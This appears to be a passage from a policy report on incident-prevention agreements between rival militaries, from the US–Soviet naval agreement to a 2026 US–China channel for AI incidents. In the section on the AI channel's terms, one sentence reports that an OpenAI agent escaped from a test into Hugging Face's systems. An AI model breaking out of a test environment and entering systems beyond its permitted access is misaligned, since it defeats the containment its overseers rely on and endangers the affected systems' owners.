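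The size of the fall depends on what counts as an incident. Bogart (2018), in *Book Review*, points out that Winkler's book *Incidents at Sea* lists about 250 encounters before the agreement and more than 300 after it. The earlier total covers 27 years, while the later one covers 44 and includes encounters with the Chinese navy, so the average fell from about nine listed encounters a year before 1972 to seven a year afterwards. Winkler's list is of notable cases and leaves out most minor incidents, so it can't refute the steeper fall of 60%, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on that figure.

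Even a steep fall in incidents after the 1972 agreement might have had other causes. Incidents also dropped markedly from late 1968 through 1969, before the Soviet government had agreed to talk, and rose again in 1970. Redden and Saunders think that American complaints were one reason for the earlier drop. Since the number of incidents could change this much without an agreement, comparing the years just before and just after 1972 provides only weak evidence that the agreement worked. Better relations could also have made both navies more careful and led their governments to sign.

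Relations worsened after 1979, and changes in American strategy brought the two fleets into closer contact. Yet in 1985 Navy Secretary John Lehman said incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s, as the Federation of American Scientists records. This counts against the explanation that good relations alone kept the number of incidents low, since the number should then have risen again.

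Lehman also said in 1983 that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next yearly meeting "and those practices stopped" (quoted in Winkler, 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*). The Soviet side complained in turn about how American pilots approached its bombers, and the Americans changed their procedures. This is better evidence than the totals because it connects a complaint under the agreement to a change in behaviour. Lehman had an interest in the navy's success, but served in an administration that had little wish to flatter Moscow.

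The first serious test came in October 1973, when the two countries backed opposite sides in the Arab–Israeli war and sent nearly 150 warships to the eastern Mediterranean. Their navies had no serious incidents, and Pedrozo gives the agreement part of the credit. The agreement may have helped, but this case doesn't prove it, because both governments had other strong reasons to restrain their captains in such a dangerous week.

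Winkler's doctoral dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, compares the two-country naval channels of the 1970s and 1980s with how the two governments had handled air incidents in the 1940s and 1950s. They had argued over those incidents through diplomatic notes and at the UN, with mixed results. The naval channels did more to change how forces behaved. But the disputes also differed, because American flights had sometimes entered Soviet airspace. Whether a spy plane may cross a border is harder to settle than how much room two ships should give each other.

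### Afghanistan, the airliner and after

Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979. The following April, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of eight violations around the USS Harlan County, which was observing Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. The head of the American navy considered postponing the yearly review, due in Moscow on 12 May. A legal adviser at the Pentagon objected that the Soviet government might treat a delay as a breach and demand a new negotiation, and that the review was the place to complain about violations. The Americans went to Moscow on schedule.

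The Americans did decline the usual tours and lavish entertainment, Winkler writes, which annoyed their hosts. The Soviet officers kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The reviews in 1981, 1982 and 1983 were plainer than before but still cordial.

In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, killing all 269 people on board, but the naval meetings continued through the decade. As relations soured, the meetings became the only direct contact between the two militaries, according to *Cold War at sea*, and officers began using them to discuss other concerns. The agreement therefore clearly passes the fourth test for the Cold War. However, it had been in use for seven years before the first major break, and the people running a newer arrangement might not have been as loyal to it.

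The later record of the Incidents at Sea agreement (INCSEA) is more mixed. An agreement can remain legally in force for years while the meetings that make it useful lapse. The American and Russian navies held no review between November 2013 and the summer of 2015, a period that included Russia's annexation of Crimea. By the time they met again, the United States had a complaint about a Russian jet that had flown within 10 feet of a reconnaissance aircraft, Stars and Stripes reported. The navies met in Moscow in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). It is not publicly clear whether they have met since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. A separate communication line between senior American and Russian generals went out of use in the autumn of 2021, and the two countries did not agree to restore it until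 February 2026, according to gCaptain (2026).

### The Black Sea collisions

In February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately rammed the USS Yorktown and the USS Caron in the Black Sea. The American ships were challenging Soviet claims over coastal waters and had ignored verbal warnings. According to National Review (2019), a Soviet admiral had said a month earlier that foreign ships violating Soviet sovereignty in future "should be destroyed".

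The ramming was a serious failure of restraint, but the agreement was poorly suited to prevent it. Its rules govern how ships behave outside territorial waters, while the Black Sea dispute was about whether the American ships had a right to be where they were. The Soviet captains were acting on a policy their superiors had publicly announced, so clearer signals between ships could not have resolved the dispute. National Review gives the agreement some credit for keeping the collisions from escalating. That is plausible, since the two navies were used to talking, though neither government wanted a battle anyway.

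According to the U.S. Naval Institute, diplomats dealt with the underlying dispute separately, through an understanding on innocent passage, the right of foreign ships to cross territorial waters peacefully. In June 1989 the two militaries signed the Dangerous Military Activities Agreement, modelled on the naval one. It extended similar procedures to land and territorial waters and covered hazardous interference with the other side's command and control networks. A joint working group drafted it in only six meetings between October 1988 and May 1989.

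### What made the naval agreement last

Many accounts credit the people who ran the agreement. The Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) stresses that they were naval officers rather than career diplomats, and that some of them might have to carry it out at sea. They could tell dangerous manoeuvres from merely rude ones. The negotiations took only two sessions of nine days each. William Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this speed to practical talks between naval staffs, away from political attention.

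Low publicity probably helped afterwards too, because a navy could stop a practice that the other side disliked without seeming to give in. But it also means outsiders have to rely on what officials choose to disclose, which is partly why the figures on incidents are so uncertain.

The agreement's narrow scope, which left out fleet sizes and submerged submarines, let the negotiators avoid the hardest questions. The Black Sea collisions showed the danger of leaving out territorial disputes, but trying to settle those in 1972 could have made the whole negotiation fail.

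Regular meetings may have mattered most. An officer who knew that a Soviet delegation would arrive in May had a reason to collect evidence in January, and a captain knew that a reckless manoeuvre might come up in front of superiors. The Accidents Measures Agreement was also narrow and drew little public attention, but it provided for consultations only when both sides wanted them, and there is far less evidence that it was used. The comparison is imperfect because warships met all the time and nuclear accidents almost never happened, so the navies had many more chances to learn from experience.

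The Soviet navy had another reason to keep the agreement going. It was the only branch of the Soviet armed forces with a formal relationship to its American counterpart, and Redden and Saunders suggest that this raised its standing when the Soviet services competed for money. It would have lost some of that standing if it had let the yearly meetings collapse.

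## Have such agreements held between the United States and China, and between India and Pakistan?

The American and Soviet navies kept meeting through the worst years of the 1980s. Other rivals have signed similar agreements but have found it harder to make a habit of using them. The United States and China have spent nearly thirty years setting up channels to prevent military accidents, but these did little in 2001 and 2023. India and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons and have fought several wars, have exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities every year since 1992. Yet when India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan in 2022, it apparently did not tell Pakistan for two days.

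### What Washington and Beijing signed

In January 1998, the U.S. Department of Defense and China's Ministry of National Defense signed the *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety*, which officials usually call the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. It provides for a yearly meeting of two or three days, working groups of specialists, and special meetings when both sides want them, but it contains no rules for ships or aircraft. Both sides must approve the agenda, and either can leave the agreement on three months' notice. According to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, the talks are not meant to resolve disagreements between the two forces.

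The United States and China agreed on rules of conduct in November 2014, three months after a Chinese fighter flew within about 30 feet of an American patrol aircraft near the island of Hainan. According to The National Interest's *MOUs*, negotiators held several rounds of talks in both capitals to have an agreement ready for a summit that month. Like the American–Soviet naval agreement, it relied on rules that many countries had already written. The preamble to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014) cites the international collision regulations, the main convention on civil aviation and a code for unplanned encounters that Pacific navies had drawn up together. The two militaries added an annex on air encounters in 2015.

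The United States and China signed a second text at the same time, the *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military Activities*. One of its two original annexes covers briefings on speeches and strategy papers, and the other covers invitations to watch exercises. Despite the memorandum's title, neither annex requires a government to announce a missile launch, or even an exercise. The whole memorandum is voluntary, and either side can end it by writing to the other.

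The two defence ministries have also had a secure telephone link since 2008. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military Crisis Notification Mechanism for Use of the Defense Telephone Link* (2015) explains how to arrange a call. The calling side normally gives 48 hours' notice and states which official it wants to reach, the reason for the call and an alternative time. In a crisis, it can skip the notice. The other side should reply to the request in writing within 24 hours, but may decline it.

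Doshi (2020), in *Improving Risk Reduction and Crisis Management in US-China Relations*, judges most of these arrangements much weaker than the American–Soviet ones they imitate. They are less detailed and less binding, and the rules for encounters leave out China's coast guard and its maritime militia, a force of fishing boats that works with the military. The rules therefore only partly meet the second test of feasibility because the right two states signed, but some of the vessels most likely to cause an incident are not covered.

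### The collision of 2001 and the balloon of 2023

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft over the South China Sea, and the Chinese pilot died. The American crew of 24 made an emergency landing on Hainan, where China held them for eleven days while diplomats argued over the wording of an apology. The maritime agreement had been in force for three years, but it did not specify how far apart aircraft should fly. Griffiths (2010) concludes in *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building* that the agreement seems to have helped neither to prevent the collision nor to resolve the dispute.

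The two militaries did use the agreement afterwards. That September they held a special meeting on Guam about the collision, and their joint account of an April 2002 meeting, distributed by the Office of International Information Programs (2002), describes cooperative talks. But the April meeting was only the third annual meeting in more than four years.

Eight years after the collision, Chinese vessels confronted the American surveillance ship Impeccable. By Griffiths's account, some were trawlers whose civilian crews appeared to be following official direction. They manoeuvred close to the ship, and someone shone a light onto its bridge at night. The Soviet navy had promised in 1972 not to do this. The 2014 rules might have discouraged a Chinese warship from doing it, but they would not have applied to the trawlers.

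Officials on both sides have argued that the 2014 rules work. Yet the Pentagon reported at least nine unsafe encounters with Chinese aircraft over the South China Sea between March and May 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military-to-Military Relations* (2021). The rules may still have prevented other encounters, but nobody has published figures that could show whether they did. The notification memorandum also forbids either side from showing the other's notices to outsiders without written consent.

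The talks have depended heavily on politics. China restricted military contacts in 2018 after an American arms sale to Taiwan and sanctions on a Chinese military department. In December 2020 the two sides missed a planned maritime meeting and blamed each other. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, China suspended the maritime talks along with other military dialogues. The maritime talks did not resume until April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. The United States also suspended military contacts in 1989, after Chinese troops killed protesters around Tiananmen Square.

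The telephone link faced its clearest public test on 4 February 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. Washington called it a spy balloon, while Beijing said it was a civilian airship blown off course. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked for a secure call with the Chinese defence minister. China refused, and its defence ministry later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. This was the kind of event that a government might want to explain as an accident, but the refusal broke no promise, because the 2015 procedure allows the side receiving a request to decline it.

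High-level contact then stopped for months. The South China Morning Post reported that the two defence chiefs had last spoken in November 2022, and that Beijing called formal meetings impossible while Washington kept sanctions on Li Shangfu, who became defence minister in March 2023. China dismissed Li that October, which Axios' *Scoop* (2023) said removed an obstacle, and in November Biden and Xi agreed to restore the military channels. The two sides have rarely used the telephone link since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

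Dangerous encounters seem to have risen and fallen with the leaders' relationship more than with any written agreement. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the decade before. It reported fewer after Biden and Xi met. The 2014 rules were in force during both periods, which suggests that Chinese pilots flew more carefully because their superiors told them to. This fits Doshi's view that no effort to reduce risk will succeed without Xi's explicit approval.

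### Why Beijing distrusts safety rules

American aircraft and ships regularly collect intelligence close to the Chinese coast. Chinese officials object to these operations and think that rules making them safer help them continue. When Foreign Minister Wang Yi visited Washington in October 2023, he reportedly scoffed at a question about military guard rails and said the best one would be for the United States to keep its commitments on Taiwan. Magnier's *Xi-Biden summit* also quotes Zachary Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute, who thinks Beijing sees such mechanisms as ways to constrain China.

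To illustrate the objection with invented numbers, suppose a surveillance flight is worth 10 units to Washington and a collision would do it 20,000 units of harm. If careful Chinese pilots keep the chance of collision at one in 10,000, the expected harm is 2 units and the flight is worth making. If Chinese fighters fly close enough to raise the chance to one in 1,000, the expected harm is 20 units and Washington should not make the flight. A safety rule that brings the chance back down to one in 10,000 makes the flight worthwhile again, so by accepting the rule China gives up its means of discouraging the flight. Doshi describes the dangerous intercepts as a tactic to deter American reconnaissance.

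Game theorists would call this contest chicken, after the dare in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Both countries want to avoid a crash, but each wants the other to give way, and the pressure to do so comes from the danger of a crash. A hotline call after a collision would still help both countries. Rules to prevent collisions are harder to agree on because they decide which country has to give way.

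American flights have continued for decades despite the intercepts, though the intercepts may have limited their number or kept them further out. The objection also weakens as Chinese forces operate further from home. Doshi expects China's growing global presence to give it an interest in such rules, as the Soviet navy's own intelligence ships may have done for Moscow. Doshi also says that Beijing used to fear that closer contact would expose its military weakness, but that this fear has faded as its forces have caught up.

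### The memorandum of September 2026

By 2026 Beijing wanted a new agreement, but Washington was hesitant. After Xi's state visit that September, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) listed the summit's results, including a channel for AI incidents. After the list, it added that the two militaries had agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) noted that the statement gave little detail.

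The memorandum would add to a series of promises to communicate. In November 2025, when the telephone link was already 17 years old, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that both countries should set up military channels to calm any problems that arose, according to Indo-Pacific Defense Forum's *U.S., China seek direct military communications to 'deconflict and de-escalate'* (2025). There is still a case for something new. A Chinese analyst quoted in UDN's *防台海擦槍走火？*, a Taiwanese news report, said that the existing channels suit close encounters between ships or aircraft but could not handle a nuclear crisis or a confrontation over Taiwan.

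Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) reports that officials from the two militaries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate. They signed nothing. UDN's sources said that the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about how much the memorandum should cover, while Beijing seemed ready to finish it. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but an official Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention the memorandum.

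Neither government had announced a signing by 3 December 2026, when The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) again described slow progress and disagreement inside the American administration. The presidents were due to meet again within days, so this could change quickly. For now the memorandum fails the first test, although it has only two parties, a modest subject and the support of both leaders. Three American institutions have to agree among themselves first, so in practice the negotiation has more than two parties.

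The older channels were working again by then. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, officers from both countries met in Shanghai and reviewed a year of encounters under the 2014 rules, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren use these talks as a model for AI.

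### What India and Pakistan promised

India and Pakistan signed their first nuclear agreement on 31 December 1988, after several years of rumours that India might bomb Pakistan's uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta. Each country promised not to attack the other's nuclear facilities or help anyone else to do so. The agreement covers reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and stores of radioactive material, and on 1 January each year the two countries exchange the latitude and longitude of these sites. Like an accident agreement, it leaves both sides free to build what they like, though it is not strictly one, since bombing a reactor is a deliberate act.

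The lists of nuclear sites that India and Pakistan exchange are secret, and nobody inspects the sites. In the first exchange, in 1992, each country reportedly left out one enrichment plant. Even an incomplete list has some use, because a government that bombs a listed site can't later say it did not know what the site was. A government that leaves a site off its list also gives up the agreement's protection for that site, or at least makes that protection harder to claim.

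In 2005, India and Pakistan also agreed to notify each other before testing ballistic missiles. Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) compares this to the launch notices that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on in 1988. The 2005 agreement does not cover cruise missiles, which fly under power like small aircraft.

The February 2007 agreement between India and Pakistan on nuclear weapons accidents closely follows the American–Soviet agreement of 1971 in requiring each government to maintain safeguards, give immediate notice of an accident and avoid misinterpretation. It also covers accidents that could spread radioactive fallout across the border, and requires the government responsible to act to limit the radiation. The governments can use the hotlines between their foreign ministries and between their directors general of military operations, the senior officers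 who oversee each army's operations.

The 2007 agreement between India and Pakistan was to last five years. They extended it in 2012 and again in 2017, which took it to February 2022. It is uncertain whether they have renewed it since.

### The missile of March 2022

On the evening of 9 March 2022, an Indian missile took off during what India later described as routine maintenance. Pakistan's air defence tracked it as it flew towards an Indian test range, turned and crossed the border. It flew 124 kilometres through Pakistani airspace in less than four minutes, then crashed near the town of Mian Channu. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. The missile was widely identified as a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India and Russia developed together.

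Pakistan's military was the first to announce the missile crash, at a press conference the following evening, and demanded an explanation. Its foreign ministry summoned the senior Indian diplomat in Islamabad. India gave no public explanation until 11 March, when its defence ministry blamed a technical malfunction and expressed regret. Pakistan complained that India had not told it immediately, and Bloomberg reported that India had not used the hotline between the two armies.

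Bloomberg also reported that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile in reply, but held back because something about the launch seemed wrong. If so, Pakistan held back because its officers guessed correctly, with only minutes to assess an object that could in principle have carried a warhead. Neither country had an ambassador in the other's capital at the time.

No agreement clearly required India to call Pakistan. The 2007 agreement covers accidents with nuclear weapons, and India treats the BrahMos as a conventional weapon. That agreement had also expired the month before, unless the governments had renewed it. The 2005 agreement covers planned tests of ballistic missiles, not accidental launches. The 1991 airspace agreement came closest. It requires each air force to investigate accidental violations promptly and report the result, but it was written with aircraft in mind. Similarly,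 the 1972 naval agreement did not cover the Russian jet's harassment of a drone.

But India could have called Pakistan without a legal duty to do so. The staffs of the two countries' directors of military operations normally speak every week, so the line was open and familiar. An explanation would have been most useful while the missile was in the air or soon after it landed. Officials in Delhi may not yet have known what had happened, or may have hoped to find out more before admitting anything. In August 2022 India dismissed three air force officers, saying they had departed from standard procedure. India also turned down Pakistan's request for a joint investigation.

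A government can't use a hotline to warn a rival about a mistake until one of its officials recognises the mistake, reports it upwards and gets permission to disclose it. A missile takes minutes to arrive, and these steps can take much longer. India's delay might have come from embarrassment, confusion or both, and it is hard to tell which from the outside.

### The fighting of May 2025

After gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir on 22 April 2025, India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. Pakistan soon said it reserved the right to suspend all its agreements with India. On 7 May India struck targets in Pakistan, and the two countries attacked each other with missiles, drones and artillery for four days.

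The ban on attacking nuclear facilities appears to have held. Rumours spread that India had hit Kirana Hills, a site with suspected links to Pakistan's nuclear arsenal, but the Indian air force denied it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, said it knew of no radiation leak from any Pakistani nuclear facility. Even without the agreement, India would have had strong reasons to avoid such a target, above all fear of nuclear retaliation. On 1 January 2026 the two governments exchanged their lists of nuclear facilities for the 35th year in a row.

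The military hotline also survived. On the afternoon of 10 May, the Pakistani director of military operations used it to call his Indian counterpart, and they agreed to stop firing that evening. American officials had been telephoning both governments, so the hotline was not the only reason for the truce, but it gave the two armies a quick way to settle the time and terms. This is better evidence for the hotline's value than 2022, when it was not used. However, the armies used it to end a deliberate conflict that both sides wanted to stop, rather than to explain an accident.

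### Survival on paper and use in a crisis

The four tests give different results for arrangements that might all look successful in a list of treaties.

| Arrangement | Agreed? | Right parties? | Used in a real incident? | Survived a break? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China maritime talks (1998) | Yes | Yes | Only after the 2001 collision | Stopped 2022–2024, then resumed |
| US–China encounter rules (2014) | Yes | Not the Chinese coast guard or militia | In routine encounters, with mixed results | Yes, on paper |
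| US–China defence telephone link (2008) | Yes | Yes | China declined the 2023 call | Suspended in 2022, later restored |
| US–China crisis memorandum (2026) | Not signed by 3 December | – | – | – |
| India–Pakistan ban on nuclear attacks (1988) | Yes | Yes | Apparently respected in May 2025 | Yes |
| India–Pakistan nuclear accidents agreement (2007) | Yes | Yes | No known use | Renewal uncertain after February 2022 |
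| India–Pakistan military hotline | Yes | Yes | Reportedly not in 2022, but yes in 2025 | Yes |

The Indus Waters Treaty helps explain why some of these arrangements last. India and Pakistan signed it in 1960 with the World Bank's help, and it divides six rivers between them. It survived their wars of 1965 and 1971 and the Kargil conflict of 1999. India suspended it on 23 April 2025, the day after the killings near Pahalgam. The treaty matters far more to Pakistan, which lies downstream and depends on those rivers for most of its irrigation, so India could punish Pakistan by suspending it.

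The yearly lists offer no such opportunity, because India would gain little by withholding its own and would lose Pakistan's in return. The lists have therefore lasted partly because they require little of either country. China's decision to suspend the maritime talks in 2022 looks more like India's decision about the rivers, because Beijing knew that Washington wanted the talks more than it did. If one government values an accident channel much more than the other does, the channel is likely to be among the first things suspended in a quarrel, even if its subject is modest.

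Suspending an agreement doesn't always stop the warnings it provides for. In August 2025, with the Indus treaty still suspended, India warned Pakistan of dangerous floods. It did so on humanitarian grounds, through its diplomats in Islamabad rather than through the commission the treaty had set up for the purpose.

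## What have the United States and China agreed about AI?

The United States and China have agreed to create a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, and have affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments have put these commitments in writing. The only source so far for a third commitment, that humans will take part in major military actions involving AI, is a television interview with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. All three are political commitments, and none limits what either country may build.

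### From a promise of talks to the nuclear statement

When Biden and Xi met near San Francisco in November 2023, they agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI. Sandia National Laboratories describes the subject of the talks as the technology's risks and opportunities, a very broad subject. The presidents did not say what the talks should produce.

Officials from the two governments met in Geneva six months later, in May 2024, with different aims. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American side, which saw the talks as a specialised channel for managing AI risks. China's government seemed to view them more as it had viewed earlier climate talks, partly as a technical discussion and partly as a way to steady the whole relationship.

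This helps explain why Hass found the talks shambolic. A government that wants to steady a relationship can count the meeting itself as a success, but one that wants to reduce a risk needs to get a procedure, or at least a shared definition, out of it. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round while Biden was president.

The US and Chinese presidents met in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and called for prudence in developing military AI. They signed no joint document, but both governments included the point about nuclear weapons in their separate accounts of the meeting.

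The promise covers only the final decision, so it rules out a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself but not one that gives false information to the person giving the order. Suppose an AI system wrongly reports incoming missiles and recommends a counterattack within six minutes. If the president accepts the recommendation, a human has made the decision and nobody has broken the promise. The American–Soviet agreement of 1971 went further in this respect, because it also dealt with unexplained signals in warning systems.

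### The talks resume under Trump

Trump and Xi met at an air base in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, mainly to settle a trade dispute. Xi named AI as one of several promising fields for cooperation, according to the Chinese account, but the two leaders reached no agreement on it. More than two years passed between the Geneva meeting and the next official talks on AI.

When Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the two presidents agreed to restart talks on AI between their governments. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, welcomed the summit for bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic talks. In CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), Bessent went further than the presidents' agreement, saying that the two countries would establish a protocol for AI safety. He said they could have a "wholesome" discussion because the United States was "in the lead",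 which suggests that American interest in the talks could fade if China caught up.

Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, thought negotiators at the first meeting were unlikely to solve any major problem but might try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

By then Bessent was to lead the American side, and he met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, who handles trade negotiations with Washington, in New York on the weekend of 19–20 September. The AI talks had moved from security officials and diplomats to the officials who negotiate tariffs. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the discussion as part of consultations on economic and trade issues.

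In New York, Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He argued that the world's two leading AI powers should move "from opaque to more transparency" (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), the negotiators kept chip export controls out of the discussion, and China did not immediately say whether it would accept the proposal.

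### The Washington summit of September 2026

Trump had already made clear that the talks would not slow American companies down. Weeks before the summit, he told them to keep going so that the United States could stay ahead of China, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. On 24 September, the day of his main meeting with Xi, he wrote on social media that super intelligence would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is". He said China took the same position and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", apparently meaning that the Justice Department and existing American law were sufficient safeguards.

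Xi took a somewhat different position at the White House, where he said that both countries had the capability and the responsibility to ensure that AI development was "always under human control", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping says US, China have ‘responsibility to ensure AI development’*. But he didn't publicly ask Trump to slow down, and a call for human control is general enough to fit almost any policy.

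Late on 25 September the White House released its list of results, *Fact Sheet* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, identifies two separate items on AI: a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", in which the governments will exchange views on the technology's risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The dialogue's next exchange was due by November.

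China's foreign ministry also included a channel for AI incidents in its list of eight results, and Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reported that Beijing spoke warmly of the dialogue. Because both governments have confirmed the AI channel, it passes the first test of feasibility, unlike the memorandum on military crises, which three American institutions were still arguing over in December. The two governments announced the channel within a week of Bessent's public proposal, whereas the nuclear statement had taken more than a year. They may have prepared it privately over the summer, and they probably also moved quickly because they left most of the details for later.

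The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but official Chinese accounts in English still used the old term two months later. The difference would matter little if both governments meant the same systems, but neither has published a definition of what the channel covers.

### The terms of the incident channel

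Bessent gave the fullest description of the new arrangements on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding between the two countries' systems. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Exchanging testing methods would require them to reveal more than a hotline would, since a government's tests can show a rival which abilities it has found or fears in its own models. Neither government has said when this exchange will begin.

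American descriptions of the incidents that would call for a warning have varied.

| Date | Form | Incidents covered |
|---|---|---|
| 20 September 2026 | Bessent's proposal to China | AI incidents that could affect national security |
| 25 September 2026 | White House list of results | "SI incidents" |
| 10 November 2026 | Bessent's speech | Serious incidents involving a country's own models |

The November description and the September proposal could lead to different decisions about the same event. The November description might cover the incident in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped from a test into Hugging Face's systems, because it involved an American model and was arguably serious. The September proposal would cover it only if someone judged that it affected national security. If criminals in a third country used a freely downloadable Chinese model to attack an American hospital,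 the attack might well affect national security. But China's government might not know about the attack, and might not consider itself responsible for a model that anyone can copy.

Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports that the AI channel would allow either country to alert the other promptly. Nothing published about the channel indicates that they would have to. The 1963 hotline proved useful without a duty to send messages, but the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents required immediate notice.

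Many other details of the channel are missing. Berkowitz notes that nobody has explained how serious an incident must be, or what information a warning would contain. Public statements also don't say who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). InfoCom, a Greek technology outlet, observed in September that the White House had given no start date. The defence telephone link, though much neglected, does have a written procedure for calls.

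The published terms include no means of verification, though this gap is less serious than it would be in an arms limit. If an AI agent from one country enters a network in the other, the government receiving the warning can partly check it by examining its own network, but it can't check for incidents that its rival never mentions. The lack of a threshold for when to warn the other country may cause more trouble, because an official with an hour to decide will find it easier to do nothing if no rule clearly applies.

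### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. Bessent described this agreement in three ways during the interview, and the differences matter:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
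- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

Some warships carry guns that can track and shoot down an incoming missile without waiting for an order, because a sailor would react too slowly. Under Bessent's first description, the two countries would have to stop using these guns in automatic mode, unless switching the gun on counts as involvement. Under the third, the guns could fire by themselves once a human had launched the operation, and perhaps drones could choose their own targets. Involvement is also a weaker requirement than the "control" in the nuclear statement. A person who approves a machine's recommendation without time to examine it is involved in the decision but might not control it.

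The Chinese account leaves unclear which version the presidents meant. According to Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. This is broader than Bessent's account because it concerns AI in general, but less definite because it presents Xi's view of what the two countries should do rather than something they had agreed. It contains nothing about military operations.

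VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported the following week that the agreement was not in any written statement released after the talks. Xi may well have agreed in conversation to something like what Bessent described, since governments often leave parts of a leaders' meeting out of their public accounts. But both governments recorded the 2024 nuclear statement in writing, while only the US has publicly described this promise, through Bessent, whose main responsibility is the economy. It is therefore doubtful whether the Shenzhen understanding passes the first test of feasibility.

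Both armed forces also have reasons to keep the promise vague. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act faster than an adversary. Liao warned that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on machines' recommendations. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Neither policy necessarily breaks the Shenzhen understanding, but a strict version of it would interfere with both.

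Trump and Xi also met Russian President Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen that day. Bessent attributed the promise on military AI only to Trump and Xi. The meeting was an obvious opportunity to include Russia, which had resisted similar language on nuclear weapons elsewhere, though outsiders can't tell whether anyone raised the subject with Putin.

Trump described the results more loosely. At a press conference on 20 November he announced some "joint guardrails", and he told Fox News that both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". In September, however, he had wanted to leave AI exactly where it was, and at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen he had said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He may have been speaking to different audiences, or he may accept modest rules agreed with Xi but not rules from a world body.

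### Whether the channel and the dialogue have begun

By early December, there was no public sign that the incident channel had opened. Nobody seems to have sent a warning through it, so it has not yet been through the third test, use in a real incident. The two governments might have set it up quietly, but an incident channel works better if the officials who may need it know it exists and have practised using it.

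It is less clear whether the November dialogue took place. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House had promised the next exchange by that month. There seem to be no public reports of a separate meeting of officials. However, Bessent said before the Shenzhen summit that the presidents' meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count the presidents' conversation as the November exchange. If they do, they barely kept the promise. The presidents also had trade, Taiwan and drug control to discuss, so they are unlikely to have agreed on a definition of a serious incident.

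### Cooperation alongside the contest over chips

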